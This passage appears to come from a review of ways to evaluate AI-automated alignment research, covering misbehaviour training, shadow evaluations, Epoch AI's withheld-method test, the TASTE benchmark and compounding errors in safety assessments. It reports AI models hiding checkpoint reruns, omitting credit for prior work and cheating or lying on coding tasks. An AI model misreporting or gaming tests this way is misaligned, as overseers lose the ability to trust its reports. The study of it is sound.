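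The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the bad option, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. Using these fuller responses and nearly three times as much training data lowered it to about 1%, so by this test the problem was almost solved.

But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

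Data that looked quite unlike the test gave better results. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain by misbehaving. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas similar to the test had, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. This dataset was the best of many the team tried, so its test score may somewhat overstate the improvement. The broader audit is stronger evidence, and so is the difference between the training data and the test, because a model can't do well on the blackmail scenario by imitating advice about a copyright dispute.

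### From the same benchmark to a new setting

Even a good audit uses artificial conversations, and a model may behave better because it recognises a test. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded for beneficial behaviour in a small part of its training, then evaluated partly on real users' conversations, with privacy protections. The model also improved on these conversations, which makes it less likely that the gains existed only on benchmarks. A comparison model trained on the same data but rewarded only for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement, which suggests that the gains came from rewarding beneficial behaviour.

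The tests below are ordered from closest to the original benchmark to furthest from it, with the invented honesty paper as the example. All of them need a measurable outcome, and Chen and colleagues caution that success on such outcomes may not carry over to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. A reviewer who can run only one test should choose the one closest to what the paper claims. If the method fails it, the earlier tests can help show why. Each result should come with the number of methods tried on the same test and a measure of how useful the model remains.

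1. **The same model on the same 400 prompts.** This shows how much the score varies when the model answers again and the judge grades again.
2. **The same method with new random seeds.** Averaging several new training runs exposes a lucky one.
3. **New prompts of the same kind.** The second version of the honesty paper failed this test.
4. **A different honesty benchmark that the agent has never seen.** It should come from another source and preferably use another format, so that a trick tied to the style of the first benchmark stops working.
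5. **An open-ended audit.** An auditor invents situations in which the model might mislead someone, including ones that look nothing like the training dialogues.
6. **Other models, including larger ones.** Someone retrains them with the same method, because a trick that depends on one small model's habits may do nothing for another.
7. **Ordinary use.** The developer compares how often the model misleads real users before and after the training, in conversations that nobody wrote as a test.

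## Grading by experts who already know the question

A reviewer can retest a jailbreak rate on new prompts, but no benchmark contains the answer to an open question, such as whether a model's personality breaks down into separate traits. One way to judge an agent's answer is to ask people who have already worked on the question but haven't published their findings.

In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and writes its own paper without seeing the original. The original authors then grade it as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues devised the method for their study of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8.

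Polish should count for little in such a test. The agent can't find the answer online or recall it from training. The graders have spent months on the question, so they know which ideas tend to fail, which datasets are too easy and which earlier papers already contain the obvious solution. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded one of the papers, recognised that the method it recommended was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. A conference reviewer with only a few hours could easily have mistaken it for a new method.

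The study didn't test this resistance very hard, though, because both papers were badly written. Nobody knows how these experts would have reacted to a well-written paper with the same flaws.

A shadow evaluation also needs a question that people have already answered, so reviewers can't use it to grade a paper on an open question. It tests the agent, and they can use the result as evidence about that agent's other papers.

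### Two unpublished papers

Both questions came from submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether one can break a language model's persona into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights. The second, from Nguyen's team, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models give no warning when new data no longer resemble the examples they were given. The agent had to use the model's internals to build a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

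The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach, and they helped set the budgets. Each agent had internet access, rented graphics processors and $3,000 in model credits. The deadline was originally five days, but the researchers added a sixth after the agents handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

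| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The literature searches impressed the graders, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. But David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Nguyen thought the only respectable result in the TabPFN paper was that its detector beat two existing ones on artificial data. The detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data (guessing gives 0.5), and the agent hadn't run the two existing detectors on it.

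Twelve of the study's collaborators made forecasts before seeing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Of the eleven who forecast whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, nine expected this to happen, but neither agent got stuck.

### Promising ideas dropped after weak tests

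Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The most damaging was poor judgement about how much evidence a conclusion needs.

The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours. It did this using real tables with changes it had made itself, and used data with real changes only in a few final experiments. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one.

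A negative result from a small experiment says very little. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a small test would detect the effect only 20% of the time if it were real. (The test also gives a false positive 5% of the time.) A negative result then raises the probability that the idea doesn't work from 50% to only 54%:

P(idea fails | negative result) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

If the test would detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same negative result raises the probability to 90%. An agent that ran the weak test on six ideas would drop all six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶) even if they all worked.

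The agents presented negative results like these as findings. In the TabPFN paper, the individual results were probably correct, since Nguyen said that in his experience those signals don't work. The mistake was the "huge leap" from those results to a general conclusion.

The Personas agent's negative results are harder to interpret. It tested whether its training could cause emergent misalignment or reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), and found neither. Africa pointed out that both effects are hard to produce, and suspected that the agent's small, partly hand-written training sets largely explained the result. That also casts doubt on the study's most interesting finding, that training on the style of harmful answers doesn't cause broad misbehaviour. If the same amount of training on actually harmful answers wouldn't have caused it either, we can't conclude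 anything about style from the experiment. Reviewers of a negative result should look for a positive control, a comparison like this one in which the experiment has to detect an effect that everyone agrees is there.

### Criticism answered with caveats

The second failure was in how the agents used criticism. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer found many of the same faults as the human experts:

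| Human expert's criticism | AI reviewer's comment on the same paper |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the five traits without a principled reason | "hand-picked, near-orthogonal-by-choice stylistic traits" |
| The text is dense and so hedged that it hides what the agent did | "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| A few failed signals don't show that no signal works | "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage" |
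| The paper offers little that earlier work didn't | "largely confirms an existing prior" |

In about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the papers as honest, but they didn't redesign the experiments. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

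Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The reviews were also too lenient, mostly recommending a weak reject for papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents also favored positive reviews. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which barely distinguished accepted from rejected papers in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this verdict in their final reports, even though other tools were far more critical.

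Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for stating all its limitations, and sometimes overstating them. But an agent can admit a flaw in one sentence, while fixing it could take days of experiments, so a frank limitations section is another credibility marker. Reviewers can best use it as a list of things to check, because one of the items may invalidate the paper.

Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as the AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues are therefore cautious about concluding that AI reviewers can already recognise bad research and that agents only need to listen to them.

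### Restarting, budgets and instructions

Another failure was that the agents didn't start over when an approach failed. After the TabPFN agent ruled out its six approaches, it had more than 100 hours left and could have started a fresh copy of itself that knew nothing about the failed attempts. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that a detector based on the model's internals had no advantage. The study's design may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and had no option to report that it had failed.

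The agents also managed time and money badly. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions over the week. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, which exceeds the NeurIPS limit of nine and would have led to rejection without review. One agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool it had.

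Kirgis and colleagues checked the code and logs and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment to get a better result. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned its headline claim. Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught each one.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

The main runs used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work for days at a time). To see whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's own scaffold, Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and sent the agent back to work.

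This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did find and use a dataset with real changes in it, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. It handled its budget differently but no better. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and began to scale up its best candidate only when most of the money was gone. Like the first agent, it honestly reported a negative result.

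### Epoch AI's withheld training method

The research group Epoch AI ran a related test in which the withheld answer was a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent advance in training language models that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

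The score is the percentage of SDPO's gain over the existing method that the agent achieved, so 0% means no improvement and 100% means matching SDPO.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training time and counted only the part that was within the rules, the share fell to 15%. Sol seems to have copied even that part from earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

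Neither model's write-up gave that impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical training many times, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both explained their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Most of this was misleading by omission, so a reader who checked each sentence might have found nothing false.

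Sol behaved differently in the two studies. On the TabPFN question it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a failure, but in Epoch AI's test it hid its reruns, possibly because Epoch AI gave it a score to raise. A model that can't improve its method can still raise its score by trying again, but an open question has no score to raise. This is only a guess, since the first study had one run and the second had one task.

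### Measuring overstatement

Suppose a research team has an unpublished training method that lowers a model's rate of false answers from 38% to 18%, a gain of 20 points. They give an agent the same problem, and its paper reports a fall to 22%, or 80% of the known gain. The team then retrains the model several times with the agent's method and gets an average of 34%, which is only 20% of the known gain and a quarter of the gain the paper claimed.

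Retraining alone would have revealed that the 22% was too low. The withheld method lets the team judge claims that retraining can't test. If the agent's paper describes a fall of four points as close to the best possible, the team can reject that claim because they know a fall of 20 is possible. They can also refute a claim that nothing works, and recognise their own idea if it turns up under a new name.

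The later part of Epoch AI's test gives real examples. Before Owen and Bye finished writing, new models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. SDPO works, so those experiments must have been faulty or too weak, but a grader who didn't know that could have found the decision to give up quite reasonable. Another, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. A grader who didn't know the answer might have credited Astra with a discovery.

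A reviewer can use an agent's average overstatement on withheld problems to correct its other papers only if the agent exaggerates by similar amounts in those papers. For example, if it typically reports four times the real gain, she could divide its claims by four. The contrast between Sol's two write-ups suggests that the amount of exaggeration may vary too much for this to work.

### How far the objections go

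Two rejections are weak evidence by themselves because the sample is so small. If the agents' true chance of success had been 30%, as the collaborators guessed, both papers would still have failed 49% of the time. Two failures out of two are compatible with a success rate as high as about 78% at the 95% confidence level. Kirgis and colleagues rely more on how far the papers fell short and on finding the same failures in every run, including two earlier trials with a less capable setup. Epoch AI's test is also small, with a single withheld method.

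SDPO is also a demanding standard. Its inventors may have tried many ideas that failed, and other researchers certainly did, but only the successes become well-known papers. A good researcher with 3,000 hours of GPU time might not have rediscovered it either. Because no people attempted the same task under the same conditions, the 15% figure measures how far the agents were from a notable success but can't show how they compare with an average researcher.

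The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa showed some sign of this preference when he wrote, in a side comment he said he wouldn't put in a real review, that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". But his main criticisms don't depend on that preference, and anyone can check whether the agent justified its choice of traits. The AI reviewer, which had no competing paper to defend, raised several of the same points. Kirgis and colleagues have also released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, although they are withholding one agent's paper and logs until the original paper is public.

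*Into the Unknown* (2026), a later study, removed part of this bias. It had scientists judge three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, one each from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The follow-ups were anonymous and in random order, so the scientists couldn't favour a particular model, though they knew that all three were by AI. The study also used grading criteria written before the scientists had seen any of the follow-ups. On average, these criteria covered 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists later raised and 89% of their criticisms of scientific quality and impact, so most of their objections followed from standards that existed beforehand. A stricter test would mix in follow-ups by people and not tell the graders which were which.

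The scaffold could have held the agents back. A bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each restart lost some of the information the agent was tracking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two papers were about equally poor despite the different number of restarts, and that the run in Codex failed in similar ways. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the early trials, but this had little success. A similar setup with an older model had built and released an iPhone app, so the scaffold could evidently support a long engineering project. Still, eleven of the twelve collaborators had said that a better scaffold would or might rescue a failed run, and the single repeat in Codex doesn't rule that out.

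The original authors also had months and far more computing power than the agents. But the agents had only one question from each paper to work on, and they left most of their credits unspent. That is a good reply for the two main runs but a weaker one for the repeat, in which Sol ran out of money.

### Newer models

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best models available. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also help explain its failure in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and stronger models.

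Since then, tests of newer models have found rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and less on tasks that need judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's wider update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a test much like a shadow evaluation. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, graded them. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

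Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Neither of these tests used a withheld paper, and nobody can simply rerun the earlier shadow evaluations on a new model. The Personas paper became public in July 2026, so later models may have read it, as Astra had apparently read about SDPO. Each new shadow evaluation needs another unpublished paper and authors willing to spend days grading an agent's attempt at it.

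## Judging which research proposals are worth pursuing

Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received questions that experienced researchers had already thought worth months of work. Usually somebody has to choose the question before there is any result to check. Agents make this choice harder because they can write far more proposals than anyone could carry out. To build *TASTE*, their benchmark of research judgement, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 proposals for each question, each for a project that would take one or two people four months.

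A research group can't directly test whether it chose the right proposals, even in hindsight, because it never learns what would have come of the ones it turned down. In alignment, a project's importance can also depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. For example, a method for catching models that hide their aims is worth far more if such models become common than if they never appear.

Two invented proposals each have a clear question, a comparison model and a sensible timetable. One would train a model on dialogues in which a speaker admits a mistake, then check whether the model admits more mistakes in similar dialogues. The other would check whether a model trained to be honest stays honest after a company trains it further to sell insurance. The mistakes project is almost certain to "succeed", because models generally learn what they are trained on, so nobody would learn much from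 its success. The result of the insurance project is uncertain, and the company could act on it.

### How Baig and colleagues built TASTE

Baig and colleagues built *TASTE*, which compares models' choices between safety proposals with those of experienced researchers, in five steps:

1. **Questions.** They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them. With some that the team wrote, 45 questions made the final set.
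2. **Proposals.** Opus 4.6 answered each question with 80 proposals. Rounds of AI grading, with some human review, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. The grading favoured proposals that resembled the human ones.
3. **Individual scores.** Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, took part. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored every proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
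4. **Discussion.** The four split into pairs, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores separately.
5. **Filtering.** Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals.

Only 14% of the researchers' scores were a 4 or a 5, and about half were a 1 or a 2.

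### Why agreement rose

To see whether the scores reflected more than one person's taste, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two colleagues in the other discussion pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
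| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise from 53% to 68% therefore needed both discussion and the confidence filter. Discussion by itself did nothing for overall agreement.

The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points. It is also the highest result among several combinations. The 42% also suggests the data are noisy, since there is no obvious reason why researchers with medium confidence should agree with their colleagues less often than chance. However, agreement rose for all seven researchers who had strong preferences after discussion, although six of them had eight comparisons or fewer.

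The transcripts make it plausible that discussion helps. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct either problem. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Discussion can reveal these differences without resolving them.

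Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, no better than one confident researcher alone. So if the improvement is real, it came from the conversation and the confidence ratings that followed, and a group that collects scores by email would not get it.

Keeping only pairs with a two-point gap raised agreement again, to 77% on the final benchmark. In most of these pairs the proposals answered different questions, and often no single colleague had read both, so Baig and colleagues drew one colleague's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. Agreement was 83% when they counted only pairs in which the same colleague had scored both proposals, but that left just 50 of the 92 pairs.

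### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, at 60%. The uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so this score is barely distinguishable from guessing, if at all.

The best of 19 scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will typically score about 5 points above or below 50%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average. The models' scores averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is close to what 19 guessers would produce. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, got 56%, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5 got 51%.

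Some better evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it rose by the same amount in a harder version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both. But these tests all used the same 92 pairs, so they confirm each other less than tests on new pairs would.

Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, including the three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released in July 2026. On a test this small, a score a few points under 50% could easily be due to chance. But a model can also score below 50% by consistently favoring proposals for a quality that researchers don't value, and Baig and colleagues found a likely example.

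The researchers had instructions to judge the ideas, not how well each one answered the question. The models received the same instructions but seem not to have followed this part. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 31% of the time when both proposals answered the same question and 69% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised agreement on same-question pairs to 47%. The same change raised agreement by an average of 17 points across five leading models, although there were only 18 of these pairs.

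Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. The models could therefore detect a quality that researchers valued, but it was barely reflected in the models' choices.

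### What a score on TASTE means

The answer key records which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which ones produce useful results. If safety researchers share a mistaken view of what matters, a model that reproduces that view will score well.

The key also reflects the judgments of very few people, with one researcher supplying 38 of the 92 labels and three supplying 79. When models saw examples of past ratings, some looked for these people's habits. In one explanation, a model described a researcher as a "conservative scorer" who marks down ideas that rely heavily on synthetic data. With examples, the score of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. An agent that learned such habits could write proposals to suit them without having better ideas.

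The researchers also had little time, with 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Some proposals were outside their specialty. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match researchers to narrower areas, which seems sensible because many disagreements were about how a technique would behave.

The filtering was necessary because a test needs an answer key that people can agree on, but it means the 77% applies only to clear cases. A group choosing between two arbitrary proposals would be closer to the unfiltered data, where researchers agreed with each other about half the time. The group would also most want help with borderline choices.

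Even the gap between people and models is less certain than it looks. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Excluding those pairs leaves 52, on which researchers agreed about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scored 62%. This shrinks the gap from 17 points to 8, which could be chance with so few pairs. The people who set the answer key had also talked to a colleague first, while the models worked alone.

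A near-chance score on the easier cases is reason enough not to let a model choose a lab's projects. But the benchmark is too small to show which model has the best judgement, and developers who train models to score well on it could easily mistake luck for progress.

### Carrying out the ideas

A more demanding way to judge a proposal is to do the research and evaluate the result. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

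Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones. After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures (novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality). This closed the gap, and on many measures the human ideas moved ahead. Researchers were assigned ideas at random because the keenest might otherwise have picked the human ones.

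This is the best evidence that a proposal's appeal on paper can mislead experts, and more so when a model wrote the proposal. The ideas concerned natural language processing and came from a 2024 system, which limits what the results show about today's agents. The final verdict was also still a reviewer's score, so it could miss a project whose importance becomes clear only years later. Each idea took more than 100 hours to test, so no group could screen thousands of proposals this way.

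Other tests score the outcome automatically. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model chooses experiments for a given problem. The model designs each experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model then decides what to try next. The coding agent is always the same, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer. Each run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

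The score is the expert's computing time divided by the time the model needs to match the expert's result, so a model that needs half the time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it could match a result that took the expert 40 hours of computing in about 17. The model was compared with the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, which is harder to beat than an average expert's attempt.

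Judged by outcomes, a recent model already does better than experts, but models remain near chance at predicting researchers' preferences. These results are compatible because in *TasteVal*, people had already chosen the problem, and every experiment returned a number. A model can be very good at raising a score without being able to identify which scores are worth raising. The measured rate of progress also depends on the metric. Sherburn found that the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final performance doubled only about every 15 months.

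Predicting an experiment's result takes less work than running the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a system two ideas for the same problem, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and given a tool to search earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs published after the original model's training data ended. Ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing.

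On the natural language processing pairs, the system was right 64% of the time and a group of 25 human experts 49%. If experts can't tell which of two methods will work, a proposal's claim that its method will work shouldn't count for much. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was also 64%, and that result is probably the better guide for new proposals. These predictions are made before there is a paper whose style or statistics could reveal the answer, unlike the replication forecasts described earlier.

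Citations are the easiest outcome to collect. Baig and colleagues mention earlier work that measures research taste by how many citations papers get or how quickly they get them. But citation speed favours methods that many researchers can use straight away, in subjects that are already popular. A study that persuades one company not to release a dangerous model might gain few citations. Citations are also weak evidence of whether a result replicates, and a proposal has no citations yet.

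### Would an empty proposal pass?

An AI judge would probably rate the mistakes project highly. If the question were how to make models admit their mistakes, few proposals would answer it more directly, and models tend to reward direct answers. In one discussion for *TASTE*, a researcher marked down a proposal for "just executing the prompt", while the other researcher liked it for being a simple first step. The first researcher's objection is the right one to make to the mistakes project.

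In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40 and with their formatting tidied, into the real selection process for the Fellows Program without telling the reviewers. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written either of them. Baig and colleagues think the middling rank partly reflects models' ability to write good proposals and partly reflects the limitations of quick reviews.

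In a separate comparison, researchers chose AI-written proposals over human ones about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split may not mean the proposals were equally good. If judges choose at random, even an empty proposal will win about half its comparisons.

*TasteVal* takes the question as given, so it could not reject the mistakes project. The project would also easily pass a test of predictions, since almost anyone could predict the result. But the same predictions can show how little the project would teach. If several researchers write down what they expect before it starts, and they put the chance of success at 97%, learning the outcome would give them about 0.2 bits of information on average. An experiment that is equally likely to succeed or fail would give them 1 bit. A coin toss also gives 1 bit, so the researchers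 should also say what they or a company would do differently after each result, which they would struggle to do for the mistakes project.

If a project would only show a large effect that nobody had doubted, the most likely way to expose this would be to carry it out and have experts review it. A group can't do this for every proposal, but it could run a few small pilots, including some of rejected proposals chosen at random. Without pilots of rejected proposals, it wouldn't find out how many good ideas it was turning down.

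## Why errors can survive review and add up across many papers

A company deciding whether to release a model has to combine many papers into one judgement about whether the model is safe. It could choose good proposals, check every log, retest every result and still get that judgement wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could easily happen if agents do most of the research, even if none of them tries to deceive anyone.

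Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan, proposed by several AI researchers, in which today's agents help people align a slightly more capable agent, which helps align the next, and so on until the agents are far more capable than people. At each step, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next agent is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low enough, the company releases that agent and puts it to work on the next assessment. The plan could also fail because agents sabotage the research or nobody finds a solution, but Bowkis and colleagues leave those possibilities aside.

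### The argument, premise by premise

1. The company needs an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated, so that a stated risk of 1% really means about 1%.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The most important are deciding how much a proxy reveals about a model's real behaviour and combining many related pieces of evidence.
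3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people do it or agents that learned from people's judgements.
4. Agents' errors will be harder to find than people's.
5. Other sciences correct such errors over time, but in alignment the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.
6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time. Rewarding them for human approval won't achieve this, because reviewers approve of some of the errors.

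The second premise is plausible but hard to prove. The researchers who judged proposals for *TASTE* agreed only about half the time, so some must have been wrong. But the premise requires errors that most reviewers share, and nobody can count those without knowing the right answers.

The fifth premise doesn't fit current models very well. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that these models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. A company that misjudged such a model would probably find out before the model did much harm. The premise matters more for later models that are better at hiding their misbehaviour.

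### Five reasons agents' errors might be harder to find

Most of the argument also applies to research by people. Only the fourth premise implies that agents are worse than people, and Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for it.

One reason errors survive review is that training for approval removes the ones reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose each of an agent's drafts contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and training removes nine of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. The drafts are now better, but a reviewer who used to find the ten obvious errors finds only one, and she may conclude that the paper is nearly free of errors when it still contains nine subtle ones.

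There is some evidence that AI models try to make their work look successful when it isn't. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which draws on its author's experience, describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger or harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But people caught all of these cases, so they can't show how many errors go unnoticed.

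Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested. In the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents found the hidden answers in a way that none of the researchers had expected. They changed their prediction for one test question at a time and watched whether the score rose. This was cheating rather than an honest mistake, and the researchers did detect it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, the agents' worst faults were familiar ones, such as drawing sweeping conclusions from small experiments. Unfamiliar errors clearly occur, but there are no figures for how often they get past reviewers.

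The third reason is that agents' errors are correlated, because many agents are copies of one model or were trained on much of the same data. This reason has the best evidence of the five, and the next two subsections cover it.

The fourth reason is the volume of papers. If reviewers miss one serious error in every 50 papers, an assessment based on 20 papers will probably contain none, while one based on 1,000 will contain about 20. The number of pairs of papers that might share a flaw also rises, from 190 to 499,500. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers under pressure to work quickly will miss a larger share of the errors, which seems likely, but they give no measurements from alignment research.

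The last reason, that agents may produce arguments people can't follow, is still conjecture, and the evidence so far is against it. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying their agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. But they expect ideas to become harder to follow if developers reward only the final score, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could follow, but nobody knows how to write most safety arguments in that form.

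### How ten papers can carry the weight of two

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten may assume the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong even though the evidence looks strong.

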